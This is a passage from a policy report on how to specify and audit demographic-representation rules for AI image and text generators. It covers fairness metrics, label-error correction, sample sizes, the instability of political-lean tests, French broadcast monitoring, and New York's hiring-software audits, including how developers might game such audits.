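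The rule would also have to specify whether it applies within each picture, across pictures, or both. A model could draw one team of three men and another of three women, which would be balanced across the two pictures but not within either. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) therefore measures variety within each group picture separately from balance across pictures. Its method, which adjusts the people in a picture one by one, increased the variety of race and gender within pictures for all 30 occupations tested. Racial balance across pictures also improved for every occupation, but gender balance did not always improve.

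### Groups that overlap

A model can balance gender and race separately and still leave out some combinations of the two. Suppose half of its pictures of chief executives show white men and half show Black women. If the rule requires equal shares of men and women and equal shares of Black and white people, the model meets both targets without ever showing a Black man or a white woman.

Jung and colleagues address this with a worst-case measure called Multi-Group Proportional Representation, or MPR:

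MPR = the largest value, over all tests c, of |average of c among the outputs − average of c in the target population|

Each test c divides people into two sets by their attributes, such as "older women" and "everyone else". In one version, a person scores +1 in one set and −1 in the other, and each test may combine up to a fixed number of attributes. The MPR is then twice the largest total variation distance for any combination of that many attributes, so it runs from 0 to 2. For the chief executives above, the MPR is 0 when tests use only gender or only race, but 1 when they use both, because half of the pictures would have to change to produce four equal groups.

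The researchers found weaknesses in methods for making image models fairer by measuring MPR for pictures of people in several occupations. They based the target on a set of photographs balanced by gender, age and race.

| Method | MPR, gender only | MPR, gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| UCE | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 |
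| Training to reduce MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The comparison favours the researchers' own method, in the last row, because they trained it on the measure they used for scoring and set up UCE and FairDiffusion to correct only gender. Still, a developer might do the same correction under a law that mentioned only gender, and the large scores in the last column show what such a law would miss.

Adding attributes quickly becomes impractical. Jung and colleagues cite a case in which 27 attributes produce more than 7 billion overlapping groups, so measuring each one would take billions of pictures. The MPR formula allows simpler tests that consider only a few attributes at a time. Someone still has to choose those attributes, and the rule would not protect groups that the tests leave out.

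### How close is close enough

A tolerance has to allow for chance, because a model that meets the target can still fail an audit, and this becomes more likely as the number of prompts grows. If a rule allows 45 to 55 percent women and an auditor generates 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, a model whose true share is exactly 50 percent would pass for any one occupation about 73 percent of the time, but for all ten only about 4 percent of the time. With 1,000 pictures per occupation, it would pass all ten about 99 percent of the time.

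A regulator could instead fail a model only when its result is too far outside the limits to be explained by chance. With 100 pictures, it might set the cut-offs at 35 and 65 percent. But a model with a true share of 40 percent, which breaks the rule, would then pass for a given occupation about 87 percent of the time. Generating more pictures reduces both problems. When that costs too much, the drafter has to decide whether developers or the groups the rule is meant to help should bear the risk of error.

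Averages of distances have a less obvious flaw, which is that chance pushes them up because a distance can't be negative. With 20 pictures per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would have an average total variation distance of about 0.09 from a fifty-fifty target, no matter how many prompts the auditor used. Almost any model tested this way would exceed a limit of 0.05. The tolerance also has to allow for errors in labeling the pictures.

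### Can a model meet a declared target?

A precise rule is of little use if no developer can comply with it. Nizam and Davis built a system meant to meet a chosen target without retraining the image model. For a prompt such as "a doctor", a language model looks up population figures if the user wants them and writes several versions of the prompt, such as "a doctor with dark skin". The system then requests pictures from each version in the chosen proportions. They tested it on 30 occupations, with 50 pictures per occupation before and after the change, and scored the results against equal shares of light, medium and dark skin.

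| Image model | Average alignment error before | Average alignment error after |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The system brought all four models much closer to the target, but a small alignment error can make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. Shares of 47, 27 and 26 percent would give an error of about 0.03, yet roughly 14 percent of the pictures would still be in the wrong group.

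Some of the published figures also conflict. In the unmodified pictures of high-status jobs, at least 69 percent of people had light skin and under 2 percent had dark skin, which implies an error of at least 0.22, but the paper's table gives 0.179. The percentage improvements it lists for DALL·E 2 don't match the errors beside them either. The overall direction is clear, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

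Simpler ways of changing the prompt increased the error. EntiGen, an earlier method, raised the average error for Realistic Vision from 0.129 to 0.378 because between 77 and 93 percent of its pictures showed dark skin. Nizam and Davis attribute this to the training data, in which captions mention dark skin more often than light skin. Asking for dark skin therefore has a strong effect, while asking for light skin has little. A developer that asked for each equally often could badly overshoot the target for dark skin.

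The target and the measurement also need to use the same categories. When the researchers asked their system for 80 percent Black people, 10 percent Indian, 5 percent white and 5 percent Asian, 86 percent of the pictures showed dark skin. The pictures moved in the intended direction, but nobody can tell from skin tone whether they met the target, because people of one race have many skin tones.

Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, came closer to an exact match by generating more pictures than they needed and discarding some. Their target was equal shares of 16 groups, which combined two genders, two age ranges and four racial categories. When asked for a portrait of a healthcare worker, the image model HiDream produced only three of the groups in 1,000 pictures, all of them young women. When instructed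 to choose a group at random, it produced only five.

Naming a group in each prompt worked much better. All 16 groups appeared, and 97 percent of the pictures matched the request. Selecting from those pictures then brought the final set almost exactly to the target, but required generating about three pictures for each one delivered. Another model, Flux, needed about five. The match to the target depends on the accuracy of the labels, which came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tripling the number of pictures would be expensive for a company that serves millions of people, but naming groups in the prompt achieves most of the improvement and costs less.

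### Which choices are technical and which are political

A drafter could turn these decisions into a rule that two auditors would apply the same way. The rule could read, "For each of 100 published prompts that name an occupation, women must make up 40 to 60 percent of the people in 1,000 single-person pictures. A model passes if it meets this standard for at least 95 prompts." It would also need instructions for sorting unclear faces and handling refusals, but it is still more exact than the American requirement of "ideological neutrality" or the Canadian requirement of "equitable" airtime for political parties.

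Once someone has decided what the rule is for, statisticians can settle some of its details, such as how many pictures a given tolerance requires, how often a compliant model would fail by chance, and which formula suits a particular target.

The choice of target is political, and more data would not settle it. Someone who wants pictures of pilots to match today's workforce would still disagree with someone who wants girls to see more women flying planes. Nizam and Davis, Jiang and colleagues, Mucher and colleagues and OpenAI all measure the balance of outputs but decline to say what the correct balance is. The choice of categories is also political, because it determines which groups can complain that a model leaves them out.

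The rule would have to specify whether outputs are counted separately for each prompt or pooled across prompts, because that choice determines whether it addresses stereotypes. If a legislature left the choice to engineers and they pooled the counts, a model that always showed women as nurses could comply with a law meant to prevent showing them mainly that way.

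## How accurately can outputs be counted?

The sample rule above requires women to make up 40 to 60 percent of the people in 1,000 pictures, so an auditor has to decide who is in each picture. Auditors can do this accurately enough to find large gaps, but not to enforce narrow limits for small groups. Political and cultural leanings in text are harder to measure, because the result can change with the wording of the question.

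### An audit of 45,000 pictures

The audit by Mucher and colleagues used 150 prompts. Fifty named an occupation, 50 a place and 50 a surname. US courts and agencies already accept all three as indirect evidence of racial discrimination. For each racial group, the researchers chose occupations, places and surnames in which that group is especially common, so the prompts probably call for more racial variety than ordinary requests would.

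Each prompt also asked for a plain, ID-style portrait of one person facing the camera, which makes faces easier to classify than in a street scene. The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt from each of three models, or 45,000 in total. They used fast, cheap versions to save money, so the results do not show what each company's best model would produce.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the faces by race, and the researchers compared the shares for each prompt with US census data. The table shows the average total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match.

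| Type of prompt | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Occupations | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Surnames | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| All prompts | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

All three models showed fewer Black people than the census figures suggest. The shortage was worst in Imagen, where Gemini labelled only 172 of about 15,000 faces as Black. Imagen fell short of the census for every prompt with a Black census share above 5 percent, and the largest gaps were for places and surnames with a share above 40 percent. Flux had almost the same average distance as Imagen, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss this problem.

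The models ranked differently on skin tone. The researchers used software to find the skin in each picture and measure its lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Among faces labelled Black, the average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. Stable Diffusion had the most varied skin tones, both overall and within racial groups, so a regulator would rank it first for variety of skin tone but last for matching the census. Measuring skin tone instead of race would still produce errors, because lighting and shadows affect the measurement.

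### How often people and software agree

To check Gemini's labels, two members of the research team sorted 300 randomly chosen pictures themselves. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people guessing at random would sometimes agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between each person and Gemini. If chance alone would produce agreement on 30 percent of the faces, these values mean the two people agreed on about 85 percent and Gemini agreed with each of them on about 80 percent. Gemini was therefore almost as consistent with the people as they were with each other.

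The Hispanic category was much less reliable, with a kappa of 0.46 across all three raters. If 15 percent of the labels are Hispanic, then when one rater labels a face Hispanic, another agrees about 54 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the other label was White in 59 percent of cases and Asian in 33 percent. Gemini used the Hispanic label more often than either human rater did.

Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. Researchers can ask a real person their ethnicity, but a generated face has no person behind it to ask. Two raters who share an assumption about what Hispanic people look like will agree, and there is no true ethnicity to check their label against. A rule would have to define the correct label, perhaps as a panel's majority vote, before anyone could calculate an error rate.

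Comparing faces with a census is also difficult because the census records how people describe themselves, while Gemini classifies faces by appearance. Gemini might classify many Americans who call themselves Hispanic as white, so its counts might not match the census even for photographs of a perfectly representative group of Americans. An auditor could estimate this gap by running Gemini on photographs of people who have stated their own race and ethnicity, then adjust the target to match how Gemini would label a representative population.

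### What label error does to a quota

Even a fairly good classifier can give a misleading count. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the people in a model's pictures. The classifier recognises 80 percent of the group's members but gives their label to 5 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people pictured, it correctly labels 80 of the 100 members and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 others. The count is 125, or 12.5 percent, so the model would pass a rule that required at least 12 percent.

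The count is too high even though the classifier misses one member in five, because there are nine times as many people outside the group as in it. For larger groups, the missed members matter more and the count becomes too low. The same error rates give these results:

| True share | Counted share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 50% |

With these error rates, a developer could remove a group entirely and the count would still put the group's share at 5 percent. If a developer raised a group's share from 10 to 20 percent, the count would rise by only 7.5 percentage points.

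An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the count:

true share = (counted share − false-label rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-label rate)

In the example, this is (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

To use the formula, the auditor must measure both error rates on a large, separate set of pictures with trusted labels. A check of 300 pictures, the number Mucher and colleagues used, would include only about 30 members of a group that makes up 10 percent of the people shown, and 270 other people. If the classifier mislabelled 5 percent of those 270, the true false-label rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 7.6 percent. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, even if the recognition rate were known exactly. Measuring the false-label rate to within one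 percentage point would take pictures of about 1,800 people from outside the group.

Labelling errors matter more when a group is rare. If Gemini had wrongly labelled 1 percent of Imagen's other faces as Black, those mistakes would account for almost 150 of the 172 faces it labelled as Black. The true error rate may be much lower, but an auditor should still check small counts by hand.

Error rates can also vary with the kind of picture. A classifier that works well on ID-style portraits may make more mistakes with crowds, profiles or dim lighting. It may also be better at recognising one model's faces than another's, which would make a comparison between the two models unfair. The auditor would therefore need to recheck the classifier for each model and after any update that noticeably changed the model's pictures.

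Correcting several categories at once requires knowing how often the classifier assigns each label to faces from each group. With the five racial categories in the audit, that means a table of 25 rates. The method works badly when people in two categories look alike. If the classifier labelled 55 percent of Hispanic faces and 15 percent of other faces as Hispanic, the auditor would have to divide by the difference, 0.40, which would increase a 3-point margin of error to 7.5 points.

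Label error affects total variation distance too. If the classifier mislabels 20 percent of the faces, the distance for a prompt could be wrong by up to 0.20, although mistakes in opposite directions usually partly cancel out. Stable Diffusion's average was 0.14 higher than those of the other two models. Gemini labelled all the pictures, so its mistakes probably affected the three models in similar ways, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the exact distances.

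### How many pictures an audit needs

Chance adds a second kind of error. In about 95 percent of samples, the share in the sample will fall within this margin of the true share:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true share and n is the number of pictures.

| Pictures | Margin when the true share is 40% | Margin when the true share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
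| 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.6 points |

An auditor needs four times as many pictures to halve the margin of error. A margin of 6 percentage points might be acceptable for a group with a target of 40 percent, but for a group with a target of 10 percent, it could hide a shortfall of more than half that target.

Small samples can also miss a group completely. A group that makes up 10 percent of a model's output will be absent from a sample of 20 pictures about 12 percent of the time. OpenAI's test of ChatGPT's image generator used 20 pictures per prompt, which would be too few to check a quota for a small minority. For a group with a 1 percent share, an auditor would need about 300 pictures to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one member.

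Generating more pictures does not reduce label error. In the earlier example, a million pictures would still give a count of about 12.5 percent instead of 10. At 1,000 pictures, the margin of error from chance is already smaller than this 2.5-point error, so the auditor would do better to spend the remaining budget on checking labels.

The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. Mucher and colleagues give Flux's average distance a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.309 to 0.320. That interval is too narrow to reflect the differences between prompts, whose distances had a standard deviation of 0.174. If the 150 prompts were a random sample of all similar requests, the interval would be about 0.28 to 0.34. Stable Diffusion would still be clearly further from the census than Flux. But the researchers chose the prompts deliberately, so even the wider interval may not describe what ordinary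 users would see.

Auditors can confidently detect large failures despite chance and label error. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. If a model had exactly the right share for every occupation, and those shares were near 30 percent, a sample of 100 pictures per occupation would put about 10 of the 43 outside that range by chance, compared with the 35 the study found. It is much harder to tell whether a model with a 38 percent share has broken a 40 percent minimum.

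### Do the measured leanings of language models stay the same?

Researchers usually measure a language model's cultural or political leanings by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The model's answers often depend on how they ask the questions.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical variation between countries, measured as the standard deviation between the human results for 15 countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

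Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to choose between saving people from two countries, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between the 11 countries tested.

The neutral answer is probably closer to what the model would say in conversation, while the forced choice might matter if someone used the model to rank people for aid. But a regulator testing for equal treatment could pass or fail the same model by adding or removing the neutral option.

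How a model generates its answers also matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small open models with people who had taken the World Values Survey. Libovický measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's average answers, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The same measure between pairs of countries ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

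A model from the French company Mistral scored 0.022 against American answers when it explained its reasoning and chose its words with some randomness, which made it look about as close to Americans as another Western country. When it always took the most likely next token, it scored 0.188 and looked further from Americans than any two countries in the study were from each other.

People's answers to different questions tend to go together. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Despite the better score, the relationships among the Mistral model's answers differed from the American pattern more than any two countries' patterns differed from each other. A model can therefore match a population's average answers without resembling the people in it. Libovický recommends taking dozens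 of samples and using several measures.

Political tests of models show both a real pattern and a lot of noise. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire. It scores people from left to right on economic issues and from libertarian to authoritarian on social issues, with both scales running from −10 to 10. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings, using 14 languages in all.

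On average, most of the models leaned left and libertarian. But their scores changed considerably with the language, the phrasing of the instructions, the format of the answers, and whether the model was asked to write a free-text answer before picking an option. A single run of the test could therefore misrepresent a model whose average lean is fairly consistent.

Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the test's scoring formula and found that a model can get a political score without responding to the statements. If it always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", it scores about 4.4 points towards authoritarian. The researchers removed this effect by rearranging the options and averaging the results, but a model that picks options by position or at random then scores exactly in the centre. Their smallest model scored close to the centre, and its answers were no more consistent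 than chance. A regulator who required a score near the centre would reward a model like this for political balance.

Some measures are more stable. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes a test in which models support or oppose parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes switched sides when the researchers reworded the prompt, but larger ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, rarely did. The overall ideological pattern stayed the same under every wording. Motions may work better than general statements because they propose something specific. Researchers have also started to include rewording in their tests. For example, *PoliticsBench* (2026) paraphrases each role-play scenario in several ways while keeping the people, stakes and decisions the same.

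A regulator could make a text audit repeatable by publishing the questions, languages, answer formats and number of runs, and averaging the results. But the score would describe only how the model answers that questionnaire. The auditor would have to test separately whether it predicts what the model writes when a user asks for help with an essay on immigration.

### How France counts people and speaking time on air

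French regulators have faced many of the same problems on television, where they have published an annual "barometer" of who appears on screen since 2009. Arcom, the current regulator, explains its method in *La représentation de la diversité de la société dans les médias* (2024). Observers watch 19 channels for two weeks a year, mainly from 17:00 to 23:00, and record each person who speaks. They note whether viewers would perceive the person as white, black, Arab, Asian or other, along with characteristics such as gender, age and disability. Each person receives a weight from 1 to 6, depending on their role and the length of the programme. An audit of group pictures would need a similar rule to decide whether a face in the background counts as much as the main subject.

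Between 2013 and 2023 the observers recorded almost 500,000 people. The share perceived as non-white stayed at around 15 percent, with an average of 11 percent in news programmes and 18 percent in drama. A count this large can reveal differences between types of programme, but it is still not entirely certain what the observers counted. Arcom gives the number of people recorded in 2023 as 43,810, while its *Grands axes de réflexion* (2025) puts it at more than 47,000 for the same two weeks.

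The barometer has no official target for perceived origin. According to meeting notes from the Ministère de la Culture (2016), France's Constitutional Council ruled against collecting data on race and ethnicity in 2007, but the ruling did not affect data on perceptions, such as the barometer's. The national statistics office publishes figures on immigrants and their descendants, who made up about 21 percent of the population in 2021. Arcom warns against comparing its 15 percent with that figure, because the 15 percent is based on appearance and the 21 percent on ancestry. The same objection applies, less strongly, to comparing generated faces with the US census. Arcom uses its figures to encourage channels to correct unexplained gaps, not as strict quotas.

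Gender is easier to judge, but the result still depends on what the regulator counts. In French news programmes, magazines and documentaries, women were 39 percent of the people on air, had 37 percent of the speaking time and accounted for 31 percent of the first names spoken aloud, according to Arcom's *La représentation des femmes dans les programmes audiovisuels qui concourent à l’information* (2026). These programmes would meet a 38 percent minimum on the first measure but miss it on the other two. The average also hides large differences between segments. In a quarter of them, more than 70 percent of the people were men, and only 8 percent of segments had exactly as many women as men.

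France's closest equivalent to a requirement on viewpoints is its monitoring of politicians' speaking time. Arcom told an Assemblée nationale hearing in 2025 that broadcasters send it a monthly list of the politicians they have hosted and their speaking times, and that it compares the totals with each political group's weight every quarter. Label error should be small because politicians usually have a known party and a clock can measure speaking time. The totals can still mislead because they don't show what time of day the politicians were on air. Electron Libre reported that Arcom issued a formal notice to Radio France in June 2026 after finding that almost 60 percent of the Rassemblement national's speaking time on France Inter fell between midnight and 5:59.

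Commentators are harder to count because most have no declared party. In July 2025 the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, said that Arcom should look for a "manifest and lasting" imbalance across a channel's whole programming and need not rule on the leanings attributed to individual speakers. This avoids thousands of disputed labels, but two people could reasonably disagree about whether an imbalance is manifest.

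A chatbot's answers could raise either problem. If a rule required equal space for each party's published position on a policy, an auditor could count the words given to each, much as Arcom counts minutes. If it required balance between left-wing and right-wing views in general, the auditor would have to decide which way each passage leaned without a party label to go by.

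## Could a developer pass the audit without changing what users get?

A developer could pass an audit without changing much for users if it knew which prompts the auditor would use or could influence how the auditor counted the results. Broadcasters and film distributors met content quotas in similar ways. The table pairs four of their methods with possible equivalents for a generative model.

| Method used with content quotas | Possible equivalent for a model | Evidence |
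|---|---|---|
| Playing required songs when few people listen | Balanced results only on audited or little-used prompts | Observed in image search |
| Repeating a few songs | Showing the same few pictures again and again | Inferred |
| Making cheap filler | Adding a background figure or a stock sentence that counts towards the share | Inferred |
| Exploiting the definition of what counts | Choosing categories, comparison groups or exclusions that improve the score | Observed in audits of hiring software |

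Neither observed case involves a generative model, and neither proves that a company meant to deceive anyone.

### Image search results for "CEO"

In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson reported that image searches for occupations slightly exaggerated gender stereotypes and could change people's beliefs about who does those jobs. The findings attracted wide attention, and Google's results for "CEO" and some other occupations became more balanced. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah tested whether the improvement held when the search terms changed slightly.

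Fixing the results for one search term often did not fix them for similar terms. When two University of Washington researchers searched Google and Bing for "CEO United States", almost all the top pictures showed men. For "CEO UK", all of them did. Yet the results for "CEO" alone matched the actual gender balance of the job, according to the university. One of the researchers, Shah, wondered whether the bias had "only been fixed on the surface".

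The researchers then searched for ten occupations, with and without "United States", on Google, China's Baidu, South Korea's Naver and Russia's Yandex. They collected more than 18,000 pictures, up to 200 per search. Adding "United States" changed the share of women on all four search engines, most visibly among the first 50 pictures. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also gave different results, but that gap shrank as the researchers counted more pictures. An auditor who counted all 200 could therefore miss an imbalance that users see on the first page.

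This pattern might arise because a search engine's engineers corrected only the best-known searches, or because adding a country name changes which web pages match a search. Outside researchers could not tell which explanation was right. The results are several years old, so they don't show how these search engines behave now.

Feng and Shah demonstrated a more general correction. They reordered the results so that each new picture came from the group furthest below its target at that point in the list. For the search "CEO United States", the distance from the target fell from 0.172 to 0.021, where 0 is a perfect match. The method works for any search, provided someone can supply a target and label the people in the pictures.

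Image generators can show a similar gap, as Kolors did between English and Chinese prompts. An English-only audit would have missed it, although nothing suggests that the developer adjusted the model to pass one.

### Repeated pictures and superficial additions

An auditor who only counted women and men would not notice if the same woman appeared in every picture of a female engineer. The auditor can check for this kind of repetition by comparing outputs with one another. If a system chose at random from 1,000 stored pictures, 100 requests would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one repeat.

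Repeats would not prove that a developer was evading the rule. A developer might reuse stored pictures to save computing costs, and models can produce repeats without anyone intending it. The rule could still limit how much repeats count, as France did with its ten most-played songs.

Superficial additions are harder to measure. A picture of a board meeting might show four men sitting at the table and a woman standing in the background. She would make up 20 percent of the people shown. A chatbot asked about wedding customs might describe an American wedding at length and add one sentence about India. A rule that only counted the cultures mentioned would give the two equal shares.

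The auditor could give larger roles more weight, as the French television observers do, and measure how much of a text is about each culture. But someone has to judge how large each role is, which creates another source of label error.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), then head of the agency that enforces the law, testified to the City Council that employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit from the past year. The employer must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants.

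The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

#### Who decides whether the law applies

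In late 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the findings and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and have different obligations. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

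A representation requirement could have the same weakness if developers decided which of their products or prompts it covered. A regulator could require any company that claims an exemption to file a signed explanation. A company that filed neither an audit nor an explanation would then be in breach.

#### Which results employers publish

Of 386 impact ratios in the published reports the students found, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit companies had clients that paid for an audit and then did not post it. Publishing a low ratio could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fine.

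In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more unfavourable results in a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. The two findings are compatible because one audit can report up to 23 ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, so many audits can contain a low ratio even if only a small share of all ratios are low. Some employers clearly publish unfavourable figures. The interviews suggest that others withhold them, but nobody knows how many.

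#### How the choice of data affects the score

Auditors may use invented test data when they have too few records of real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that assigned random scores to invented applicants. Random scores average out the same for every group, so almost any software would look fair. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes no data on its own applicants.

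The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Suppose software selects 50 percent of one group, 40 percent of a second and 35 percent of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.70 compared with the first, but 0.875 compared with the second, which no longer looks like a problem. The law requires comparison with the group selected at the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to different interpretations of which groups to include, not to deliberate manipulation.

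Auditors also didn't know the sex or race of some applicants in 83 percent of the audits, and they left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case where, for each ratio, all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 percent.

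Unclear faces could have the same effect on an audit of pictures. If 1,000 pictures show 380 women, 520 men and 100 people whose gender the labellers cannot determine, women make up 42 percent of the labelled faces, and the model would pass a rule with a 40 percent minimum. But if all the unclear faces were men, women's share would be 38 percent. The rule should require auditors to report the number of unclear cases and the full range of possible results.

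#### How well the city checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. The city agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75 percent of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right agency.

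The city had a formal workbook for checking compliance and a technology office it could consult, but it used neither in these reviews. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. The law firm expects more complex investigations based on data, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. These resources could help the agency check audits more thoroughly, but it also has to police prices, subscriptions and customer service.

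### What an auditor can learn from queries alone

An outside auditor can estimate each group's share of the outputs for a set of prompts by sending them to the model and counting the results. To draw conclusions about other prompts, the auditor has to choose the test prompts at random from a larger, defined set. If 300 randomly chosen prompts all pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the whole set would fail. If the developer knew those 300 prompts in advance, the results would reveal little about the rest of the set.

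To check whether the published prompts get special treatment, the auditor can write a new version of each one with the same meaning and compare the outputs. Without special treatment, the published version's outputs should be closer to the target in about half the pairs. Chance would make them closer in at least 16 of 20 pairs only 0.6 percent of the time, so a result that high suggests a real difference. That difference could still have an innocent explanation. For example, the published prompts might use more common words, which the model handles better.

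A developer that can recognise the auditor could pass by giving balanced results only to the auditor. The audit results would look the same as if every user got balanced results, no matter how many queries the auditor sent. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs to use ordinary accounts that the developer cannot identify, or to see what other users received.

Companies in other industries have manipulated the evidence that regulators rely on. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found systematic evidence that both regulated companies and outside auditors supplied false data. It also describes a long-standing finding that measurements become less reliable when people use them to make decisions, especially near a pass mark.

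If many models scored just above a 40 percent minimum, an auditor would have reason to look more closely but not to penalize the developers, because honest developers would also aim for the minimum.

### Published prompts, secret prompts or real use

An auditor could use a published list of prompts, a secret list or a sample of real requests. The table compares their likely strengths and weaknesses, inferred from how each would work rather than from a trial.

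| | Published list | Secret list | Sample of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability from one audit to the next | High if the list stays the same | Lower, because used prompts need replacing | Low, because people's requests change |
| Fairness to developers | High, because they can test their models and dispute bad prompts | Lower, because they cannot check in advance | Mixed, because the score depends partly on what users request |
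| Privacy | Needs no user data | Needs no user data | May expose private conversations |
| Resistance to gaming | Low | High until the developer sees the prompts | High if the records are complete and genuine |

A secret list of prompts may not stay secret for long, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt the model answers. The auditor would have to replace prompts after using them, and a later change in the score might then come from the new prompts instead of the model.

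Testing on real requests comes closest to measuring what users get, but the overall share changes with the mix of requests. A model could therefore pass one audit and fail the next without behaving differently. The auditor could avoid this by giving each kind of request a fixed weight.

The developer usually holds the records of real use, so the auditor also needs a way to check them. One method is to send requests from ordinary accounts and look for them in the records. If 300 such requests all appear with the right outputs, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the records omit or alter no more than about 1 percent of similar requests. This works only if the developer cannot tell which requests came from the auditor.

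A regulator could combine the advantages of published and secret lists by publishing the method for creating test prompts. For example, 500 occupations, 20 wordings and 10 languages would give 100,000 possible prompts. The auditor could draw several hundred at random for each audit and publish them afterwards. Developers would know exactly what the rule covered, and a developer that balanced its outputs for all 100,000 prompts would have changed what many users get. China's standard also relies on random draws from a question bank, but a company that tests itself knows the whole bank.

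The regulator could also keep a small fixed list of prompts to track changes over time, and use a privacy-protected sample of real requests to check that its prompts resemble what people ask for.

### Why the version and settings matter

The same model can produce different shares of men and women under different settings. One important setting in many image generators is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then combines them:

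guided prediction = prediction without prompt + guidance scale × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A higher guidance scale pushes the picture further towards whatever the model associates with the prompt, which can reduce variety and change who appears. A correction that works at one scale may fail at another, according to research cited in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

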